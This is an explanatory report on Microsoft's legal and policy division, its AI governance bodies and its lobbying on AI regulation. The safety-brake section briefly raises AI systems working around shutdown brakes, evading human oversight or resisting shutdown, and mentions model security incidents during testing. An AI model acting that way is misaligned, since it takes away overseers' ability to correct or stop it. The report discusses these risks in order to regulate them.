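# Microsoft's Corporate, External and Legal Affairs Division and Its Role in AI Policy

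## What the division does, who runs it and what Microsoft has at stake

Corporate, External and Legal Affairs (CELA) is the division that handles Microsoft's legal work, its dealings with governments and much of its philanthropy. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, runs it. CELA's lawyers defend Microsoft in court, and its policy staff advise and lobby legislators. The division also includes the Office of Responsible AI, which writes Microsoft's internal rules for AI and reviews the company's riskier AI systems before release.

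Smith has asked governments to regulate AI since 2018, when he called for a law on facial recognition. Critics mainly question whether Microsoft's lobbyists support the details of rules that Smith supports in general, and whether an office inside Microsoft can hold back products the company wants to sell. The answers depend partly on how the division is organized, since Smith is responsible for both the lobbying and the internal review, and partly on what Microsoft stands to gain or lose from AI law.

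### From law department to policy division

CELA grew out of the law department under William Neukom, Microsoft's first general counsel. Smith joined in 1993, when the department was called Legal and Corporate Affairs. He ran its European team for three years and was then deputy general counsel for five years, according to the World Affairs Council's *Brad Smith*. By the time he was chief legal officer, the department's work had spread well beyond law. The World Economic Forum's *Brad Smith*, a biography from that period, lists patent licensing, corporate philanthropy, government affairs, public policy and corporate governance among its duties.

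Smith's World Economic Forum biography puts the division's staff at more than 1,400. GeekWire reported from an internal memo that it had 1,600 by June 2021 and that Smith planned to add a fifth more within a year. His official biography, on the site of the UN's telecommunications agency, now gives roughly 2,000 people in 54 countries (ITU, *Commissioner — Brad Smith*). Despite this growth, Microsoft cut at least 30 attorney jobs in Washington State during its 2025 layoffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Taps New Legal Chief in Latest C-suite Reshuffle* (2025).

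In the memo, Smith (2021) said he expected many countries to pass new laws on privacy, cybersecurity, AI, digital safety and several other subjects at once. The 2021 expansion was meant to put staff in place before they did. Under his plan, CELA would deal with regulators and coordinate across the company, while engineering teams would take direct responsibility for "huge amounts of work". So even on paper, the division tells other people in the company what compliance requires but does not make products comply itself.

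### The lesson Smith took from the antitrust case

In 1998 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows operating system monopoly, chiefly against the Netscape web browser. A trial judge ordered the company split in two. An appeals court overturned that order in 2001 but upheld the finding that Microsoft had broken the law, and the company settled with the Justice Department later that year.

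Smith became general counsel in 2002. By his own account, he had made his case for the job with a single slide saying it was time to make peace. He spent the next decade settling disputes with governments and competitors. Microsoft made him president in 2015 and vice chair in 2021, according to the World Meteorological Organization's biography *Brad Smith*.

*Tools and Weapons* (2019), which Smith wrote with his Microsoft colleague Carol Ann Browne, draws on that experience to argue that technology companies should accept more responsibility for what they build and that governments should move faster to regulate it. It implies that a company will do better by helping to shape rules than by resisting them until a court imposes worse ones. In the 2021 memo, Smith put the point more modestly, telling his staff that Microsoft would be "more focused on adapting to regulation than fighting against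 it". He compared software with cars, food and medicines, and said the only remarkable thing was how long regulation had taken.

There are reasons not to read too much into this. Accommodation is easier for a company that legislators are not targeting, and in 2021 they were mostly targeting others. Representative Pramila Jayapal, who introduced one of that year's antitrust bills, said the target was the monopoly power of Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Google, GeekWire noted at the time. The memo also contains a theory of why Microsoft deserves gentler treatment. Chief executive Satya Nadella distinguishes "factors of production", such as cloud computing and business software, from "factors of distribution", such as app stores, search engines and social media feeds. He considers production the more important source of broad economic growth, and Smith placed Microsoft predominantly on that side,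 so the distinction serves the company's interests even if it is fair.

Microsoft still fought some cases. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, sued in December 2022 to block Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, Microsoft went to court, won and completed the $69 billion deal. Smith does seem to prefer settling, but he will fight when enough money is at stake.

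### Principles, a committee and an office

Microsoft's internal governance of AI began with six principles published in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, classifies them as voluntary commitments that give users no contractual rights. They are also too general to decide hard cases, such as whether a product team may sell an emotion-recognition tool to an employer.

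Nadella announced the Aether (AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research) committee in March 2018 as part of a wider reorganization, with Smith and Harry Shum, then head of AI and research, in charge (Redmond Channel Partner, 2018). It brought lawyers and researchers together to advise on particular problems. Because the committee only advised, someone still had to write binding rules and check that product teams followed them.

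That became the work of the Office of Responsible AI, which Natasha Crampton set up in 2019. Crampton, who practiced technology law in Australia and New Zealand, spent seven years helping regulated customers of Microsoft's subsidiaries there move to the cloud before becoming lead counsel to Aether. She is Microsoft's first chief responsible AI officer and has also served, in a personal capacity, on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Her office maintains the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook, and runs the Sensitive Uses review of high-risk systems. According to the UN Global Compact, it also contributes to public discussion of new AI laws and norms. Its staff can advise governments better because they know what following a rule involves, but they also have a reason to recommend what Microsoft already does.

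The Responsible AI Council sits above the office and brings together business leaders and representatives of research, policy and engineering. Smith leads it jointly with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The joint leadership matters because Smith does not command the engineers, so Scott and the heads of the product groups have to accept the result if a review goes against a product. Microsoft assigns final oversight to its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

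The office began in a group concerned with corporate responsibility. In 2021 Smith moved the responsible AI team to Privacy and Regulatory Affairs, under the chief privacy officer, Julie Brill, alongside teams that handle binding legal duties. By 2025 Crampton was presenting the company's work jointly with Teresa Hutson, head of a newer Trusted Technology Group (Hutson and Crampton (2025), in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*). This suggests that the office had moved again, into or close to Hutson's group, although a joint byline is weak evidence of a reporting line.

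### Who holds the senior posts in 2026

Smith still runs the division. *Internal memos* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Microsoft moved its communications staff out of marketing and placed them under him, so he now oversees what the company tells the press as well as what it tells courts and legislators.

Jonathan Palmer has been chief legal officer since September 2025. His predecessor, Hossein Nowbar, left after nearly three decades at the company and joined the software firm ServiceNow as president and chief legal officer in January 2026 (ServiceNow (2026)). Palmer's responsibilities include litigation, antitrust, intellectual property, compliance and corporate governance, according to The Global Legal Post's *Microsoft promotes GC to CLO role as legal chief steps down*. This makes him the person most directly concerned with the competition inquiries described below.

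Lisa Monaco, who was deputy attorney general in the Biden administration, runs global policy. She joined Microsoft in 2025 as president of global affairs, and her portfolio includes AI governance, cybersecurity and digital sovereignty (Aspen Security Forum's *Lisa Monaco*). At about the same time, Microsoft promoted C.J. Mahoney, a trade official from the first Trump administration, to general counsel for products and services. Governance Intelligence relayed the view that Microsoft wanted people who could work with both parties. In September 2025 President Trump demanded that Microsoft fire Monaco, calling her "a menace to U.S. national security" (Dave Smith (2025), in *Meet Lisa Monaco, the 57-year-old Microsoft executive Trump wants fired*), but Microsoft kept her. Mahoney left in January 2026 to become Meta's chief legal officer, and another longtime Microsoft lawyer took over his group,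 according to Gorman (2026), in *Microsoft Legal Shifts After GC Leaves To Join Meta*.

Cari Benn succeeded Brill as chief privacy officer in 2025, and her job includes AI regulation (Bloomberg Government, *Microsoft Taps Chief Privacy Officer From In-House Legal Team*, 2025). In September 2026 Microsoft promoted Jenny Lay-Flurrie, long its chief accessibility officer, to corporate vice president of Trusted Technology, the group Hutson had led the year before (Stiffler, *Tech Moves*, 2026). Crampton was still chief responsible AI officer in February 2026, when she wrote with Smith about unequal access to AI.

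### Enforcement, elections, copyright and philanthropy

Much of CELA's AI work has little to do with legislation. Its Digital Crimes Unit brings civil lawsuits against people who abuse Microsoft's services. In December 2024 it sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139. They had used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models and sold that access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities.

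The division negotiates voluntary agreements on elections with other companies. In one, signed in Munich in February 2024, 20 technology firms promised to detect and label deceptive AI content about candidates and voting. The division also promotes content provenance, which is digitally signed data attached to a file to record its origin. In 2021, Microsoft helped found the main standards body for content provenance, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

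The copyright commitment to customers is closer to a sales tool. Since September 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any resulting judgment, if the customer left the built-in filters on. Microsoft's philanthropy includes the AI for Good Lab, whose researchers used satellite images to map burned buildings for the American Red Cross after the 2023 Maui fires.

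### What Microsoft sells, owns and builds

Microsoft's largest interest in AI law comes from its cloud business, Azure, which rents computing power to companies that train and run AI models. Smith is one of the main public advocates for that business. Of the 12 posts he published on Microsoft's policy blog between September 2025 and June 2026, five concern datacenters or national AI investments, including $30 billion for the United Kingdom and $15.2 billion for the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft often needs land, electricity and permits from the governments he advises on AI rules.

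Microsoft can sell help with compliance. Smith told his staff in 2021 that rules on privacy, cybersecurity and AI would also apply to customers in other industries, and that helping those customers comply would become part of the company's mission. A complicated AI law raises Microsoft's costs, but it also gives a bank or hospital a reason to buy from a supplier with 2,000 legal and policy staff.

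The company also owns a large stake in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in which it first invested in 2019. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, that stake came to about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Under the companies' earlier contract, Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology from that point on if OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The October agreement required an independent panel to verify any such declaration and extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

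The companies amended the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technological progress, so a finding of AGI no longer ends the payments. Microsoft now has less control over OpenAI but more predictable income from it, and as a shareholder it still has a stake in any rule that affects OpenAI's growth.

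Microsoft has been hedging that interest. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. Microsoft also develops its own MAI models in its Microsoft AI unit, headed by Mustafa Suleyman. Nadella and Suleyman call this the company's "superintelligence effort" in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. In September 2026 the unit opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for the models (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The duties Smith recommends for model developers would now apply to Microsoft as well as to companies it funds and hosts.

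Competition regulators have noticed that one company holds so many of these positions. By early 2024, authorities in London, Brussels and Washington were all examining the OpenAI partnership. Smith responded that February with the AI Access Principles, which commit Microsoft, among other things, to let customers move their data to another cloud and not to use confidential information from developers on Azure to compete with them. The principles are voluntary, and no outside body enforces them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed its inquiry into the partnership in March 2025 after concluding that Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it.

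The CMA has gone further on cloud computing. In July 2025 it found that Microsoft harms competition by making its software more expensive to run on Amazon's and Google's clouds. On March 31, 2026 it said it would investigate whether Microsoft has "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator impose rules on the company's conduct. Smith replied the same day with a post about working "constructively" with the CMA on customer choice. He has recommended this approach since 2002, and this time he applied it to a case in which Microsoft is the main target.

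## What Microsoft has asked governments to require of AI developers

Microsoft's most far-reaching request is for governments to license the most capable AI models and the datacenters that train and run them. Smith made it in May 2023 and repeated it to the Senate that September. For much of the next three years, he talked more about investment and competition with China. In October 2026, he again asked for mandatory safety rules, including government evaluation of models before release, but his reported requests omitted several duties he had proposed in 2023.

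### The 2023 blueprint

Smith set out the company's position in Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a blueprint that appeared about six months after ChatGPT. It has five points:

- Governments should build on existing safety frameworks, above all the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- The law should require safety brakes on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic.
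- Legal duties should depend on whether a company builds applications, develops models or runs datacenters.
- Companies should disclose more about their AI systems, and academic and nonprofit researchers should get more access to computing power.
- Governments and companies should work together on the social problems that AI causes.

Microsoft proposed that companies selling AI to the US government for important decisions about people should attest that they follow NIST's framework. This is a light requirement, since vendors vouch for themselves. A month later, Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023) made a firmer proposal to the European Union, suggesting that public bodies buying high-risk AI could require suppliers to prove compliance through third-party audits.

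Smith compares AI safety brakes to the brakes on elevators. In 1854 Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own elevator in front of a crowd to show that a brake would catch it, and building codes later required such brakes. Under Microsoft's proposal, the government would first decide which AI systems need a brake. Microsoft suggested starting with those that affect large networks, act on the physical world, work at least partly on their own and could do large-scale harm. An AI office assistant at a power company would not need one. Developers would have to build in a way to shut the system off, and operators would have to test it regularly. The datacenter would provide a second way to intervene if the first failed.

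Microsoft itself raised the possibility that a capable enough system might work around its brake. It answered that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found that neither could evade human oversight or resist being shut down. That finding applied only to the models of early 2023, and Microsoft accepted that testing had to continue. By October 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). Those incidents weaken any argument that relies on what models cannot yet do, though they do not show that a brake would fail.

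The blueprint's legal scheme has three layers. Applications are the products people use, such as ChatGPT or a bank's loan-screening tool. Microsoft mostly wanted agencies to enforce existing law on these. For example, a bank that may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages may not do so with AI either. The models underneath, such as GPT-4, would need new rules if they were capable enough, and Microsoft wanted a new agency to write and enforce them. The datacenters that run those models would need licenses too. The heaviest new duties would therefore fall on a few model developers and datacenter operators, while the far larger number of companies that build applications, many of them Microsoft's customers, would mostly remain under existing law.

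### How licensing would work

The model license would cover only what Microsoft calls highly capable models, a small group at the frontier. A developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run and assess the model for dangerous or unexpected capabilities. Before release, the developer's staff and outside experts would test the model, and it would have to pass other checkpoints. Afterwards, the developer would monitor the model's behavior, and the limits on its use would depend on the remaining risk. Microsoft did not specify what test result should lead a regulator to refuse a license, so it is hard to tell how strict the system would be.

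Datacenter operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and might have to help enforce export controls. Microsoft included operators because few datacenters have enough computing power and specialized chips to train a frontier model, which makes them a convenient place to check that a developer has its license. One option was for operators to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run.

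Microsoft borrowed other duties from banking, where "know your customer" rules make banks verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. It calls the AI version KY3C, for cloud, customers and content. Developers would have to "know the cloud" by using only licensed datacenters. For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with a customer would have to know who that customer is. The public should be able to "know the content" through labels on AI-generated video, audio and images.

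Suppose a startup trains a highly capable model on servers rented from a cloud company. Before training, it notifies the regulator and checks that the cloud company has a datacenter license. When the cloud company sees a very large job start, it can confirm with the regulator that the startup has permission. The startup then tests the model, brings in outside experts and applies for a license to release it. If it gets the license, it offers the model over the internet from a licensed datacenter. It can monitor use, cut off a customer found to be a criminal and withdraw the model if a serious flaw appears. If a utility wants to use the model to help run a power grid, both the utility's own system and the datacenter need a working safety brake.

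Suppose the startup instead publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behavior, for anyone to download. It can still give notice and run the tests, but anyone who has copied the weights can run the model on their own hardware. The startup no longer knows where the model is running or who is using it, users can remove any labeling, and nobody can recall the copies. The blueprint would license a highly capable model for permitted uses in a licensed datacenter. Read literally, this rules out publishing the weights. Microsoft did not say it wanted such a ban, but it did note that weights are trivially easy to move across borders and that many experts think keeping them secret is essential for security.

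### Senate testimony and voluntary commitments

In September 2023 Smith took these ideas to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. They had just released a framework for AI legislation that included licenses, testing before release and an independent oversight body with the power to audit developers. *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step" and explicitly supported licensing. Smith said the risks were too important to leave to self-regulation alone. He also agreed that Congress should replace Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, with something better suited to AI.

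Smith was endorsing only an outline, however, and he said that many "hugely important details" remained open. One was the effect on open source models, which he told senators to consider deeply without proposing an answer. He was also more cautious than Microsoft's May blueprint, which said that developers should know their customers in sensitive cases, but Smith said only that such a duty "might be appropriate". Congress never enacted the framework, so Microsoft did not have to defend its support during the drafting of a licensing law.

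Smith also wanted countries to recognize each other's safety evaluations. He pointed to civil aviation, where common standards let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. Mutual recognition would save a company that sells worldwide from repeating the same tests in each country. It would also mean that a weak evaluator in one country could let a dangerous model into all the others, unless governments first agreed on a demanding common standard. The Northlines reported that a version of Microsoft's blueprint for India contained the same model and datacenter licenses.

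In the meantime Microsoft joined two voluntary efforts. In July 2023 it and six other companies promised the White House that, for frontier models, they would look for safety risks before release, share information about threats, protect their systems against intruders and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Days later Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that develops safety practices. Both efforts overlapped with the licensing proposal, but neither gave anyone the power to stop a release.

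Microsoft has continued this voluntary work. IT Brief UK reported in September 2026 that over the previous year Microsoft had worked on AI evaluation with government institutes in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore. It had also contributed to a new version of the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, an international agreement on how AI developers should behave. A law requiring such evaluations would probably change less for Microsoft than for a developer that has never worked with these institutes.

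### Objections to licensing

Critics argued almost at once that licensing would entrench the largest companies. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in June 2023 that licensing would concentrate the industry further, and that governments would struggle to enforce it as training became cheaper. In July, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching organization fast.ai, argued that licensing would give a few companies far more power than everyone else, because only they would have full access to the strongest models.

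Microsoft anticipated the charge that the rules would formally exclude smaller companies. It answered that a licensed datacenter need not belong to a "hyperscale cloud provider such as Microsoft", that developers would have several suppliers to choose from, and that a developer or a utility could qualify with its own equipment. This answer does not address cost. Security staff, audits and legal advice cost less per customer for a company with many datacenters, and a developer that could not afford its own licensed facility would have to rent from a company that could. The suppliers that Microsoft (2024) listed in discussing AI competition were mostly very large companies such as Amazon, Google, Oracle and Alibaba, with some smaller specialists.

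Microsoft also offered to help governments decide which models need a license and what the license should require. Regulators need technical advice, and in 2023 a few companies had much of the relevant knowledge. But this could also lead to regulatory capture, with the leading companies shaping the rules their rivals must meet. The blueprint has no safeguard against this beyond a general call for wider discussion. A regulator with its own testing staff would depend less on the companies, which is one reason to take Smith's later interest in government evaluators seriously.

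The objection about open models is harder for Microsoft to answer because the scheme imposes duties that assume continuing control, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot perform them. Microsoft's best reply is that licensing would not apply to most models, so the great majority of open models could continue as before. The strength of that reply depends on the threshold. If open developers reach the licensed level a year or two after the leaders, they would have to stop publishing weights unless the regulator raised the threshold. In 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency took public comments on open weights. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

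Microsoft concedes much of the third objection, that nobody knows quite where to set the threshold. The simplest measure is the computing power used in training, which a regulator can estimate in advance. But better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Microsoft still proposed starting with computing power and moving "in short order" to a threshold based on what a model can do.

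Microsoft now uses something like the second method internally. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), it watches its most capable models for early signs of dangerous abilities and assesses a model more deeply if it finds them. A regulator that wants notice before training can't use this method, because there is no model to test yet. A licensing law would therefore probably need to use computing power to determine who must give notice and measured capabilities to determine which models may be released.

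### From licensing to the AI race and back

Smith kept making the general case for regulation after 2023. In a February 2024 Euronews interview, *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life*, he suggested that the world's most powerful technology should have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk. But his priorities were different in May 2025, when he testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. He said the contest with China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted, and he asked for faster permits for electricity projects, more worker training and more research funding. Altman, whose call for licensing Microsoft had endorsed in 2023, said at the same hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

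At a summit in India in February 2026, Smith said that AI companies can act responsibly on matters such as protecting children and the future of work without legislation forcing them to (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). This seems to conflict with his 2023 testimony, in which he asked Congress to make sure that AI complied with legal protections for children. The two statements are compatible if he meant that companies should behave well while governments are still debating. His remarks in India were not about dangerous capabilities in frontier models, which were the reason for the licensing proposal.

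In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of models before release and explicitly avoided licensing. The same month the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide over a cybersecurity risk. Officials then pressed OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6. Both restrictions had eased by July. That month, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reported Smith's view that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

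Smith told Nolan that government officials were right to act on an urgent risk and that frontier models need assessment before release. He complained that export control was the only tool officials had, and that businesses cannot plan without rules. He also worried that foreign customers would stop buying American AI if Washington could cut off the supply without warning. Clear rules would therefore help Microsoft's sales abroad, even if they delayed its product releases.

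Smith's requests became more specific in an October BBC interview. *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest account. Smith wanted an emergency brake on AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices. He also wanted a legal duty to write incident reports and to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems. He thought the most important question was whether government evaluators should sign off on frontier models before release. He said voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough.

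He thought Britain should lead because its AI Security Institute was the best in the world at testing models, and because the US government does not distrust Britain as it does the European Union. However, developers give the institute access to unreleased models voluntarily. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said only that the government would consider regulating advanced models if the present system proved insufficient, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*.

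| Subject | Requests in 2023 | Requests in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency brakes | For AI that controls critical infrastructure, with a second brake in the datacenter | The same, and for autonomous devices as well |
| Incidents | Developers share important safety information with the regulator | Companies must write incident reports and tell victims |
| Release of frontier models | License from a new agency, after internal and external testing | Evaluation, and possibly sign-off, by government experts |
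| Training | Notice to the regulator before large training runs | No request reported |
| Datacenters | License for operators | Brakes in cloud infrastructure, but no license reported |
| Customers and content | KY3C duties | No request reported |
| International rules | Countries recognize each other's evaluations | Global safety rules, with Britain in the lead |

Smith has favored brakes and testing before release since 2023 and has used the milk comparison since at least early 2024, so the October requests are not a reversal. But he gave these ideas much less prominence when Washington was hostile to them, and returned to them after the government had begun restricting models anyway. The October version is also narrower in ways that suit the company. Nothing in the reported requests would make Microsoft get a license for its datacenters or report its customers' large training runs. The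 duty to tell victims is new and could prove expensive for Microsoft, which both develops models and hosts other companies' agents.

How far Smith has returned to licensing depends on what "sign-off" means. If a developer could not release a model that failed its evaluation, the requirement would be close to a license. If evaluators could only publish their findings, it would be a compulsory version of what the British institute already does. The Jerusalem Post says the request is for independent evaluators able to vet new developments, which could mean either. Microsoft had not settled the point in writing by late October, as none of the posts it lists under *Responsible AI* through October 27 sets out the proposals Smith had made two weeks earlier.

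## Whether Microsoft's lobbying matches its public position

Critics accuse Microsoft of asking for AI regulation in public while working in private to weaken it. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate influence on European law, describes a "fierce" campaign by large technology companies against EU rules for general-purpose AI. Microsoft says it supports workable rules and objects only to badly drawn ones. Smith told Fortune in July 2026 that government should not be "heavy-handed" but should "have enough of a touch to do what's needed".

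Under either account, Microsoft could praise a law in general and contest its details, so Smith's speeches can't settle the dispute. Microsoft's lobbying on particular bills is better evidence, especially on bills that would have cost it money or customers.

### Facial recognition in Washington State

Smith called for a facial recognition law in July 2018, and legislators in Washington, Microsoft's home state, took up the subject the following winter. Their two main options were a broad privacy bill that also covered facial recognition and a proposal, backed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), to halt government use of the technology. Julie Brill, who then led Microsoft's privacy and regulatory work, went to the state capitol to support the privacy bill and called it "a thoughtful approach", according to Biometric Update's *Facial biometrics specifically addressed in proposed Washington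 state data protection bill*.

Microsoft opposed the second bill. One of its attorneys told a committee that the bill would block beneficial government uses, and a representative of the state's sheriffs and police chiefs agreed. At Davos that January, Smith had declined to support a moratorium on police use when the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini asked him about one (Biometric Update's *Duelling Washington state facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*). Neither bill passed that year.

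In March 2020 Washington enacted a narrower law, SB 6280, whose sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft. This was not improper in itself, since the state's legislators serve part-time and many have other jobs. But Input's *A Microsoft employee penned Washington's sketchy facial recognition law* pointed out that Smith wrote a post praising the law and mentioned Nguyen's employer only well into it.

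The law applies to state and local agencies. It restricts ongoing surveillance and generally requires police to get a warrant for it. Biometric Update's *Washington state restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* reports that vendors must also let independent parties test their products for accuracy and bias. Smith said this requirement would "accelerate market forces" against bias and called the law "an early and important model" for other places.

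The ACLU of Washington's *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law* objects that the state authorized a racially biased technology instead of stopping it. The law gives people no right to sue an agency that wrongs them. The ACLU also objected to Governor Jay Inslee's veto of a task force that would have given affected communities a say. Inslee's reason was that the budget did not fund it, according to Inside Privacy's *Washington enacts new facial recognition law*. The sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed the law, which they thought was too strict.

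Microsoft's lobbying matched its public position here. Smith had asked for regulation, not a ban, and the testing rule placed a real duty on Microsoft as a vendor. Microsoft is more open to criticism for helping to defeat a stricter bill and then presenting the milder one as a model. The law also left private businesses, a large part of the potential market, free to use the technology as before. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law. It had therefore accepted for its own sales much of what it had opposed as a legal requirement. It limited its face recognition product further in 2022.

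### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their use, with heavy duties for systems that screen job applicants and almost none for spam filters. It did not make clear who would be responsible for a model with no single use. In 2022 governments in the EU Council, which negotiates laws with the European Parliament, began drafting duties for the developers of such models.

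PYMNTS reported that Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which chaired the Council in the second half of that year, saying it saw "no need" for a specific section on general-purpose AI. Several large developers shared this position, reasoning that risk depends on use, so duties should fall on whoever puts a model to a risky use. Critics replied that a small company building on someone else's model can't inspect the model's training data or fix its faults.

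In May 2023, within a year of that letter, Microsoft proposed licenses for highly capable models. It may have changed its mind after ChatGPT appeared, near the end of the Czech presidency. The two positions are also less contradictory than they look, because Microsoft could support licenses for a few frontier models while opposing duties on every general-purpose model. Still, when EU governments were drafting rules for developers, Microsoft asked them not to. It proposed the much stricter licensing rules only later, and mainly to Washington, where no such law was close to passing.

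Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) says technology companies kept lobbying through the final negotiations to limit the rules for foundation models, with help from some large member states. By the group's count, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry. Those figures show unequal access, but not what Microsoft asked for in its meetings. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties on these models, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral. In February 2024, soon after negotiators settled the text, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral's lobbying had also served Microsoft, which the timing alone does not show.

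The final Act is stricter than Microsoft's 2022 letter recommended. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act does not require a license before release, so on that point it is milder than Microsoft's 2023 proposal.

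The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, tells developers how they can comply with these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the duties also apply to developers who don't sign. Microsoft signed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large companies had already weakened the text, and quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called a draft "regulatory overreach". This makes Microsoft's signature harder to interpret, since a company can more easily sign a code it has helped to weaken. But the quoted paper is from Meta, which refused to sign the final version.

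Microsoft declares about €7 million a year in the EU's lobbying register, which puts it among the largest technology spenders in Brussels. Like its American counterpart, the register shows little about what a company lobbied for.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act and delay its duties for high-risk systems. Corporate Europe Observatory alleges that large technology companies shaped this and related proposals. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* lists Microsoft among the companies and associations invited to answer such allegations. Microsoft gave no response about Corporate Europe Observatory's article-by-article analysis of the proposals, according to the Centre's *Microsoft did not respond*. This silence leaves Microsoft's position on the delay unclear, but it doesn't prove the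 allegation.

The clearest documentary evidence against Microsoft in Europe concerns datacenters. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* shows that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade association it belongs to, sent the Commission identical amendments to a rule about datacenters' energy use. Outsiders can't tell which of them wrote the text. The amendments would keep all information about individual datacenters confidential, even from people who request it under the EU's laws on access to documents and environmental information. The Commission copied the wording into the rule almost unchanged. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint had called for more transparency about AI, though it did not mention energy data.

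### Federal lobbying and the ban on state laws

Microsoft spends less on lobbying in the United States than its size would suggest. It spent $9.36 million in 2025, little more than a third of Meta's total, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). In 2026 it reported $2.39 million for the first quarter (Quiver Quantitative, 2026) and about $3 million for the second. Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Microsoft's spending in the first half of 2026 was roughly level with earlier years, while OpenAI's nearly doubled and Anthropic's nearly tripled (Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*).

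The reports do not show how much of this money Microsoft spent lobbying on AI safety rules. Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter covers subjects as varied as undersea cables, the taxation of Taiwanese residents and high-speed rail in the Pacific Northwest. It names some AI bills, including the GUARD Act, which would restrict companion chatbots for minors, and also lists "AI Legislation" without further detail. Federal law does not require companies to disclose whether they supported or opposed a bill, what changes they requested or how much they spent on each subject. The reports also exclude lobbying of state legislatures, which have passed most US AI laws.

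Trade associations file lobbying reports separately from their members, which mattered in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House included a version in President Trump's budget bill that May. INCOMPAS, an association whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, lobbied the Senate to keep it, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI* reports that the four companies would not comment to the Financial Times.

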